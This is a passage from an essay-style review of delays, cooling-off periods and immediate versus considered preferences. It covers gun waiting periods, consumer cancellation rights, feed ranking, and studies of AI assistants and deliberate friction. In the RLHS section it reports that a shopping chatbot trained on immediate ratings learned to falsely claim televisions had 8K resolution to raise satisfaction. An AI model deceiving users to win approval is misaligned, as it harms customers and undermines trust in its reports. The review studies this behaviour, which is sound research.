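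Suicide bears more directly on premise 2, because the person who has to wait is also the person legislators hope to protect. If gun suicides fall and other suicides don't rise, some people are alive who would otherwise have died, and many of them are probably glad. But death rates can't show how many are glad, or how many changed their minds during the wait. Suicide attempts with a gun are fatal more often than attempts by most other methods, so a delay can save someone's life even if it doesn't change what they want at the time.

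The fall in gun sales is even harder to interpret, because sales figures don't distinguish buyers who changed their minds from buyers who couldn't come back. After Sandy Hook, buyers who faced a delay could still get a gun a few days later. Some of those who never did may have lost interest, but others may have wanted a gun just as much and been unable to take another morning off work to collect it.

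### Three days to cancel

Consumer law more often lets people act at once and change their minds afterwards. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the American cooling-off period to a 1964 British law on hire purchase. The US Federal Trade Commission gives buyers three days to cancel most door-to-door sales. At its hearings on the rule, one witness described agreeing to a magazine subscription because it was the only way to get the salesman out of the house. Congress gave borrowers the same three days to cancel many loans secured on their homes. EU law allows two weeks. Sovern found that American legislators had little evidence for any particular length and seem to have chosen three days intuitively.

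In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to offer a right to cancel. Only 200 agreed to answer questions: 175 home improvement contractors and 25 gyms. Among the 155 that said they gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

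Buyers cancelled more often when the seller told them about the right aloud as well as in writing. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned it aloud. One seller who didn't mention it said that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". But sellers chose whether to mention the right, so this wasn't an experiment. Those who did may also have made it easier to cancel.

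Sovern acknowledges that sellers may misremember or understate cancellations, and that those who agreed to talk may be more honest than those who didn't. But two surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 1981 also suggest that cancellations are rare. In one, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned had used the rule, though many had recently made a purchase they could have cancelled. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

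Low use doesn't prove that the right to cancel is useless. In the consumer survey, 78% of buyers were very satisfied, and presumably most of them had no reason to cancel. About 82% said their purchase hadn't arrived within the three-day cancellation period, so they would have discovered poor quality too late to cancel. A period that starts when the goods arrive avoids this problem, but a buyer who discovers poor quality has learned something about the product, which is different from reconsidering whether they wanted it.

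Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reached a more favourable result from a telephone survey of 1,500 people in the Australian state. Of these, 19% said they had used a right to cancel in the previous two years. The figure fell to 8% after the researchers excluded purchases the law didn't cover and cancellations made too late. Since 43% of Victorians had made or cancelled a covered purchase, roughly one in five of this group had cancelled at least once.

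The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Sovern asked what share of contracts buyers cancelled, whereas the Victorian survey counted people who had cancelled any contract in two years, however many they had signed. Most of the businesses Sovern's assistants reached were also in home improvement. Of the Victorians who cancelled, 59% had backed out of gas or electricity contracts, none had cancelled a building contract, and half had bought over the telephone. Victorians also had ten days to cancel telephone and door-to-door sales, not three.

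Victorians who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the period ran out. The late cancellations fit the model of present bias, in which people put off a tedious return until the last day. In longer interviews, people who had used their right to cancel described it as a good experience and said they would use it again. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that people approved of their second thoughts, but the researchers interviewed only 32 consumers, some of whom hadn't cancelled anything.

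### Why people keep what they could return

In Victoria, a third of people who had made a covered purchase didn't know when they bought that they could cancel. Written notices don't solve this, because people often don't read them. Sovern describes an experiment in which participants learned that they had just signed a fake consent form agreeing to do push-ups and give electric shocks. A third of them then signed the real form without reading it either.

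Ownership is another likely cause. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, some people received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. They hadn't chosen their items, so an existing preference can't explain why so many in both groups refused. People may also become attached to something before it arrives. In another study, people who received a restaurant coupon came to prefer the option it was for. A buyer who has signed for a new kitchen may similarly begin to think of it as theirs.

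People also like to think they chose well. Sovern cites research in which people rated a racehorse more highly once they had predicted it would win. Cancelling means admitting a mistake, sometimes to the person who made the sale. In the 1981 survey, 27% of dissatisfied buyers who had done nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. Another 27% thought acting would do no good, and 19% said it was too much trouble.

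Inertia would produce the same result without attachment or pride. Keeping a purchase takes no action, while cancelling may take a signed letter and a trip to the post office. Buyers don't foresee this well. Some sign because they expect to cancel if they have doubts, but are then too busy to do it. A right of withdrawal can therefore encourage the hasty purchases it is supposed to correct. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel.

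Sovern points out that attachment and inertia can't be the whole explanation, because if they were, hearing about the right would make no difference. The explanations are easier to reconcile if each applies to different buyers. Someone who never heard of the right needs to be told about it, and someone who knows about it but keeps putting off the letter needs an easier way to cancel. A longer period would do little for either of them.

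Cancellations may be rare because the law has driven out dishonest sellers. Sovern doubts this, since a seller who loses one sale in a hundred has little reason to change. But the right to cancel may deter Australian and American sellers from using the worst tactics, and surveys of cancellations can't measure sales that sellers never pushed for.

### Contracts that lapse unless the buyer confirms

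If inertia keeps people in contracts they don't want, the law could end a contract unless the buyer confirms it. Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University tested this idea in an online survey of 759 people. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period stayed with their first choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

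Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the seller between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller couldn't contact the buyer in the meantime. The proposal is close to the mandatory cooling-off period that Michel and Stenzel modelled, in which sellers may respond by changing their prices. The proposal also resembles the version of Ruth's mail program that holds her message until morning and sends it only if she confirms.

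Sovern mentions a version of the idea that predates Harrison's study, a 1970 model consumer law under which people who bought away from a seller's premises owed nothing until they confirmed the purchase in writing. Legislators mostly gave buyers a right to cancel instead, so there is little evidence of what happens when real contracts lapse unless the buyer confirms them.

An opt-in rule would almost certainly reduce the number of unwanted contracts, but it would also end some that people wanted. A buyer who has thought carefully about a new boiler may forget to ring the company on the second day and find that nobody is coming to install it. More contracts would end under this rule than under a right to cancel, but that wouldn't show that more people had followed their considered preferences, because under either rule some people end up with whichever outcome takes no effort. The survey improves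 on a simple count of cancellations because respondents said which alternative they considered better. But an online survey can't reproduce the pressure of a salesman in the living room or the discomfort of waiting for a boiler in winter.

### When people have already decided

Some delays apply to people who have already had plenty of time. In Victoria, buyers of retirement homes hardly ever use their cooling-off period. They usually spend a long time choosing, and those with doubts withdraw before they sign. The same is true of building contracts. Consumer Affairs Victoria concludes that a short cooling-off period at the end of a long process appears ineffective. It suggests that cooling-off periods help most when people sign soon after first hearing an offer and are likely to change their minds or learn something new soon afterwards.

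An unused right to cancel burdens careful buyers very little, but a compulsory wait can burden them a lot. In 1974, Congress required that home buyers receive certain information at least twelve days before completing a purchase. Buyers who were ready to move in were furious. Sovern writes that a crowd surrounded Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted for an end to the law. Some people suspected lenders of prolonging the delays to discredit the law. Congress later amended it, and by 2013 the rules required final information only one business day in advance.

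More personal decisions raise the same difficulty. South Korea and China require couples to wait before a divorce by agreement, and some US states require a wait before an abortion. Many people will have thought about the decision for weeks before the official period begins. If the number of divorces or abortions fell after such a law, the fall would include both people who changed their minds and people who still wanted to go ahead but couldn't manage a second appointment. It wouldn't include people who went ahead later than they wished, although the delay burdened them too. To judge whether the wait served people, researchers would need to count each group separately and, some time later, ask those who changed their minds whether they were still glad they had.

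Waivers let people who are sure give up these protections, but sellers can abuse them. The law in Victoria, Australia, let used-car buyers waive their cooling-off period, and at some dealers 30% to 40% of them did. Buyers often didn't learn that they were signing a waiver until they came to collect the car. For house purchases and building work, Victoria prevents this by requiring buyers to get independent legal advice first, though this adds expense.

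### A gap before the act or a right to undo it

A mandatory delay applies even to people who don't know they need it. A gun buyer in a rage doesn't have to recognize the rage or take any steps, because the gun isn't available yet. A right of withdrawal helps only people who know about it, decide they made a mistake and cancel in time. This difference probably explains much of why purchase delays measurably reduced handgun sales after Sandy Hook, while home improvement contractors hardly noticed the right to cancel.

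A required delay also works for actions that can't be undone. A right of withdrawal can't help someone who has already fired a gun. Money can be nearly as hard to recover. When the EU considered cooling-off periods for consumer credit, critics pointed out that borrowers often spend a loan as soon as they get it and then have no practical way to cancel.

A required delay makes everyone wait, including the large majority who would have chosen the same thing anyway. A right to cancel mostly spares them the wait, and more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said it had cost them little or nothing. The difference is smaller in practice, because many sellers hold back the goods until the buyer can no longer cancel. Their buyers also have to wait, and still have to act if they want to cancel.

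These comparisons involve guns in one case and kitchens and gas contracts in the other, so they differ in more than whether the law requires a delay or allows cancellation. A fair test would apply both rules to the same decision, and Congress came close to creating one in 1968. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders inform borrowers three days before they pledged their homes for a loan. In negotiations with the Senate, this became a right to cancel for three days afterwards, and the official report gives no reason for the change. If some states had kept the House version, researchers could have compared how many borrowers backed out before signing with how many cancelled afterwards, and asked both groups a year later whether they thought they had made the right decision.

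## What people choose or rate at once and what they say later

Most of the waiting experiments compared different people, so they can't show how often one person's immediate and considered preferences differ. Measuring this requires records of what the same people did or said at two different times. Agents that send messages and buy things are too new to have produced many such records, but social media companies faced a similar problem earlier, because they see what people click on but would like to know what they want.

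### Clicks and wishes on social media

A social media feed ranks posts by predicting how a user will respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. The company treated a response as a sign that the user wanted to see the tweet.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company that infers what users want from what they do to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

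Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a thoughtful part. After each post, the impulsive part carries on to the next one with probability p, whatever the thoughtful part would like. Otherwise the thoughtful part decides whether to stay. Posts are worth v each to the thoughtful part until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. An average visit lasts

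1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts, and its value to the thoughtful part is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the term with q covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the term with p covers those they saw after they had had enough. If the value of a visit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. If p is zero, the user sees 10 posts and gets a benefit of 10. If the company then finds posts that are harder to resist and p rises to 10/11, the visit doubles to 20 posts, but the benefit falls to zero because the user spends half the visit wishing they had stopped. If the company instead finds posts that stay interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.95 and p stays at zero, the visit also lasts 20 posts, but the benefit is 20. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two changes apart. With q at 0.9, the user quits the platform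 if p rises above 10/11, even though visits get longer as p rises to that point.

In this model, content that is hard to resist can be good for people. If posts also become more valuable as they become harder to resist, so that v is 2 + p, the user's benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 when p is roughly 0.68, and falls to zero only when p is about 0.95.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the failure in their model comes from inferring what people want from what they do, not from greed. But they also assume that the thoughtful part's preferences are the real ones, so the model can't be evidence that they are.

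In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) examined whether two of Facebook's algorithms reflected users' impulsive behaviour. People react to friends' posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they choose new friends from the "People You May Know" list fairly deliberately. The researchers found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They attribute the difference to the News Feed algorithm learning from snap decisions, which tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones.

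The researchers call the slower choices people's true preferences, but a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes this as shorthand, because nobody can know for certain what someone truly wants. The two algorithms differ in what they do as well as in how carefully people use them, since one ranks posts and the other suggests people. The study also doesn't follow anyone who acted quickly and then reconsidered.

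### Asking people which tweets they want

A more direct approach is to ask users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

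Overall, the Twitter users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets, so on politics, the ranking that kept people there longer differed from the one they said they preferred.

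Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by that person's answers. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want from a feed may therefore make it more comfortable without making it more open-minded. Milli and colleagues contrast this with the Facebook research and suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. But users had little chance to pick civil tweets from their opponents, because each had only about twenty tweets to choose from.

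Participants answered right after reading each tweet. The question may have made them think more than they do when scrolling, but they had no time to change their minds. The study therefore shows a gap between what people do and what they say right away, but not that they would answer differently later.

Companies have since looked for signals that take longer to appear than a click. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that companies now often optimize for "long-term value", but usually measure it by whether users keep coming back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this is an improvement because the thoughtful part of the user decides whether to visit. But that part keeps visiting as long as a visit has any value, so a user who returns every day may be getting almost nothing out of it. Denton and colleagues add that optimizing for retention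 can make problems such as addiction worse. Some platforms also survey their users, but Denton and colleagues consider measuring and optimizing for long-term well-being an unsolved problem.

The problem also arises outside feeds. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that learns to predict the diagnoses a radiologist makes in the moment, although its designers hope to capture the radiologist's reflective judgement. A developer who trains an assistant on quick ratings faces the same difficulty.

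### Messages that people wished they hadn't sent

The largest study of this kind on AI assistants comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

Sharma and colleagues were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential a doctor has, even while serving a patient well, because the doctor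 controls the patient's access to prescription drugs and much of what the patient understands about their illness.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. A single dictated email like Ruth's probably wouldn't count as severe, because that rating is for users who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives.

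The most relevant evidence for Ruth's case is about 50 instances in which people sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it at once. The published summary paraphrases them as saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked or rejected the sender, and some family conflicts got worse.

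These cases show that what happened to Ruth also happens to real people, but they don't show how often. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations, about 1 in 5,600, that users had acted against their own values. They treat this as a lower bound because they can detect regret only when someone returns to the same conversation and expresses it. They also didn't count the people who sent a drafted message and were glad they did, so the share of senders who regret it is unknown.

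The regret also has more than one possible cause. Someone who declares their love and gets blocked may regret it even if they thought about it for a month first. "It wasn't me" seems to be a complaint about an assistant's wording, which could bother someone just as much after a night's sleep unless they rewrote the message in the morning. People who regretted a message as soon as they sent it are the easiest to help, because a mail program that held it for five minutes would have let them cancel it.

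### Approval from people who may want to defer

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Those in which users showed signs of having acted against their values got one much less often than average. This is partly true by definition, since expressing regret was one of the signs.

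Users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, gave above-average ratings. Most still believed it, so they saw nothing to regret. A later rating can correct an earlier one only if the person learned something in between, and some people never find out that they were misled.

Sharma and colleagues consider it possible that people approve in the moment of what harms them in the long run, but they also suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deferring as harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes willingly enter relationships in which someone else has authority. If a user would still want Claude to write their messages after thinking it over, their thumbs-up reflects a considered preference as well as an immediate one.

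The ratings fit both explanations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, only some users bother to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that told them to decide for themselves. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask users some weeks later whether they were still glad they had deferred.

Sharma and colleagues used one of the reward models used in RLHF to test whether training on such ratings would make an assistant more disempowering. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The replies that the reward model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it didn't simply reproduce users' approval, but it didn't discourage disempowering replies either.

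### Rating an answer again two days later

Thumbs-up data usually record what someone thought of an answer at one moment. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that collects a second rating later. When someone has a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompts them to rate the answer. It then checks their Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. A booking confirmation, for example, might suggest that the person has acted on the chatbot's travel advice. When it finds a matching message, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts the person for a new rating.

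Eight people used the tool for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and for 71 of them it collected both an early and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart. Participants lowered their rating of how much they trusted the answer 32 times and raised it 8 times. Relevance ratings changed more often, falling 36 times and rising 18 times.

A study this small can show that the method works and that some people revise their ratings, but it can show very little about people in general. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and the fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If no real changes had occurred and the tests were independent, at least one of the five p-values would still have been below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Ratings of clarity changed 29 times and fell every time, but that result wasn't significant, perhaps because only a few people supplied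 the changes. The scale ran from one to five, so a rating that began at five could only stay the same or fall.

The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. One participant relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a workplace policy, until a colleague pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. Another, who hadn't rated the recipe in question through the extension, found that it had looked clear on the screen but needed help from YouTube to cook it. Participants mostly said their opinions changed because they had checked an answer or tried it out, not simply because time had passed.

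One participant did say that having longer to "sit with it" had helped them reflect on an answer's accuracy, and they raised their ratings. But they had also read several research papers in the meantime. If the reading changed their mind, they might have reached the same view in an hour.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Being asked repeatedly may also have made people more critical, and one participant said so. Homework and assignments were the subject of 69% of the recorded conversations. The participants were reconsidering whether to trust an answer, which is different from Ruth's reconsidering whether she wanted to send an email at all.

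### Showing raters what happened

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning the consequences would change people's ratings, and whether training on the new ratings would produce a better assistant. Their main test used a shopping chatbot.

1. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees three televisions but not their features, which only the chatbot can see.
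2. The customer asks the chatbot about them, then buys one or none.
3. In ordinary RLHF, the customer now rates the chatbot. In RLHS, a separate simulation first reveals the outcome, for example that the new television doesn't have 8K, and only then does the customer rate the chatbot.
4. Training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of conversation that earned the better rating.

During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the customers and the outcomes. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Liang and colleagues also set up versions in which the chatbot recommended restaurants or advised students on courses.

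They compared the ratings with a score for what the customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying something suitable scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' scores fell, eventually below zero. A customer who rates the chatbot right after buying has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the guess depends on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot could therefore earn higher ratings by making customers too optimistic. In one example it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

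When the customers saw the outcome before rating, satisfaction and scores rose together. In the same example, the retrained chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulation makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A false promise then can't improve the simulated outcome, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for making one.

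They also tested both training methods with 200 people recruited online, using chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate is based on that choice.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
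|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for what the customer got (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can be seriously misleading when the chatbot has information that the customer can't see.

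The participants' ratings changed because they learned one fact, so this isn't evidence that time helps. They didn't wait overnight or calm down, and what they wanted stayed the same because the researchers had told them what to look for. The chatbot had the fact from the start, and when it answered truthfully, satisfaction was practically the same before and after the outcome. In this setting, then, truthful answers closed the gap without any delay, as a quick search of Ruth's inbox might have done for her.

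The consequences of her email would be harder to simulate. You can check a product listing to see whether a television has 8K, but you would have to predict how a manager will react to an accusation that eleven people have read. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple simulation may not be enough where events unfold in several stages. Their chatbots were also small models from 2023 and 2024, and the participants were choosing imaginary products to meet someone else's requirements, so the size of the effect may differ for today's agents.

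### Answers that change without new facts

People also change their answers when they have learned nothing new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient and how many years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a varying order and layout so that participants wouldn't recognize them.

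The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

These figures include changes within a single session as well as between days, so they don't isolate the effect of a night's sleep. But Keswani and colleagues also modeled statistically how each person decided in each session, and found that a person's way of deciding differed slightly more between sessions that were further apart. People who took longer over the repeated choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent, even after the researchers accounted for how difficult they found each choice.

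One group of 147 fairly consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system that allocates kidneys should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and started ignoring features they cared about, in which case it should follow their earlier answers. Their choices fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people why they changed their answers.

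The study also gives a reason for caution about the others. If someone rates an answer on Monday and rates it differently on Wednesday, part of the change may be the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. Researchers could allow for this by asking some participants again after five minutes and others after two days. If 15% changed their answer after five minutes and 20% after two days, the longer delay would account for only 5 of those 20 percentage points. Random inconsistency should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so it can't easily explain why trust fell four times as often as it rose in the BITE study. The limits of a five-point scale might explain that difference.

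### Whether a later rating is wiser

A later rating most clearly deserves more weight when it corrects a mistake about something that was already true. For example, the television never had 8K, and the workplace policy was already out of date when ChatGPT described it. Waiting is also least necessary in these cases, because someone could have looked up the fact at once.

People can learn some things only by acting. The cook found out how clear the recipe was by following it, and couldn't have learned as much by thinking about it beforehand. But ratings that depend on results also depend on luck. Suppose two people ask an agent to send the same declaration of love. One gets a date and rates the agent highly, while the other gets blocked and rates it poorly, although the agent did the same thing for both. Luck largely averages out over thousands of cases, so a developer can still learn from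 such ratings, but one person's rating of one message is much weaker evidence of whether sending it was a good idea.

If only the person's mood or attention has changed, the later rating may differ without being better. The studies seldom recorded enough to separate these cases. The ratings of Claude don't show why people approved, and the kidney choices don't show why people changed their minds. Participants in the BITE study did give reasons, but they could have been wrong about what had changed their opinion.

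Denton and colleagues would look much further ahead. Their position paper, written by Google researchers, reviews other people's evidence and presents no new data. They define "alignment myopia" as focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and paying too little attention to longer-term consequences. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Asking the specialists for a second rating a day or two later would probably not have revealed this loss, because they would have been just as pleased with the AI.

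Denton and colleagues are concerned with people's well-being, which isn't the same as their considered preferences. A doctor might fully understand the risk to their skills and still prefer to finish work by six. The researchers recognize that measuring an assistant against long-term well-being raises the question of paternalism, particularly as cultures disagree about how to live well. They don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people.

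Looking further ahead also makes it harder to tell what an assistant caused. On the morning after Ruth's email, her opinion of the agent would depend mostly on the email. A year later it would also depend on whether she had a new manager, how her other projects had gone, and on a few hundred other things the agent had done for her.

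## Trials of deliberate friction in AI assistants

Developers who want Ruth's agent to slow her down can build in a delay and watch what people do. Researchers have tried this with chatbots and with programs that advise people on decisions. Most of them wanted people to check an AI's answer or do more of the work themselves, so their trials tested the effects of extra effort at least as much as the effects of waiting. No participant's assistant sent a message or spent money in any of the trials.

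### Deciding before seeing the advice

Much of this research goes back to an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. They recruited 199 people on Mechanical Turk, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Most of them had help from a simulated AI, which explained its suggestions but was sometimes wrong. One group had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Another read that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds for its suggestion. A third saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

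Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, compared with showing its suggestion and explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

These participants were deciding whether to trust an AI's answer, like the people who re-rated chatbot answers in the BITE study. Ruth instead needed to reconsider her own request, which her agent had carried out exactly as she asked.

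Later studies found that having people think alone before they use a language model can help or hinder them. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these studies. In one, by Qin and colleagues, writers had more original ideas if they thought alone first. In the other, by Zhi and colleagues, early access to a model could impair critical thinking when people had plenty of time, but supported it when they were in a hurry. An assistant that makes people start alone may therefore leave someone with a tight deadline worse off.

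### When a slow answer looks like a thoughtful one

The simplest friction is a delay before the assistant answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three tasks with a chatbot. Some created things, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, for example by improving a draft reply to a friend considering a career change. The chatbot began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

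The length of the wait made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent the chatbot, which was about six for the creative tasks and five for the advice tasks. People also copied text about as often and found the work about as demanding, however long they waited.

People did rate the answers as more thoughtful after longer waits. On a seven-point scale, the ratings were 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. People also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The same model wrote all the answers, so the wait itself probably made them seem more thoughtful. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

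This result gives little reason to hope that a few seconds of silence will make Ruth reconsider. She might instead conclude that the agent has weighed her message carefully and found nothing wrong with it. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial delay can deceive people in this way, and recommend telling users about it or letting them control it. The "processing" message in the meal experiment was also misleading, since the simulated AI had no image to process. An agent could avoid this deception by telling Ruth that it is holding the message so she can reread it.

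Tan and colleagues didn't score what participants finally wrote, so the pause may have improved the writing without participants noticing. They also excluded 63 people whose delays ran well over the intended length, which makes the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment alone would have made them.

### Making an answer harder to get

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because the wait seemed out of proportion to a quick exchange and might feel like a punishment. The six frictions they kept mostly require effort, and each applies to every exchange with the chatbot.

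Twenty-four people each wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words to general questions, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They wrote one answer with each of the six frictions, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI, in varying order. After each answer, they rated how strongly they felt that the writing was theirs, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and higher with each friction.

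| Friction | What it did | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | The user had to write at least 20 words and got back about half as many | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The user moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| User Echo | The user wrote a tentative answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
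| Hold Reveal | The user held down four keys at once to see the reply | 1.00 |

The frictions also made the work slower and more demanding. People took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Writing with any of the frictions took longer on average than writing without AI. Without AI, people also reported the strongest ownership (4.71) and later remembered 88% of what they had written, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot. If only ownership and memory mattered, people would do better without the chatbot. The frictions make sense only if the chatbot contributes something people couldn't easily produce themselves, but Chen and Gero didn't measure the quality of the answers.

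User Echo was the only friction that didn't significantly improve people's memory of their text. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, the chatbot could still give them finished prose to use. Elenchus and Less is More never gave people finished prose, and only these two made people significantly better at picking out their own sentence from three alternatives. With the ordinary chatbot, 15 of the 24 people chose correctly, compared with 23 for Elenchus and all 24 for Less is More. An agent that asked Ruth what she wanted to say and then wrote the whole email would resemble User Echo.

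Whether friction helped depended on how far people had got in their thinking. One participant liked the questions in Elenchus because they gave "directions on what you can think about". Another had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting information, so the questions got in the way. When Chen and Gero asked people to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between questions and direct help.

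### Holding the button down

People can also choose whether to spend time or effort. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) asked 29 people to have a chatbot write short stories based on three nouns. The submit button worked normally at first. In one later version, anyone whose prompt was shorter than 150 words had to hold the button down for up to a minute, and in another they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The penalty shrank as the prompt got longer, and a 15-word prompt required holding the button for 54 seconds or moving the slider 203 times.

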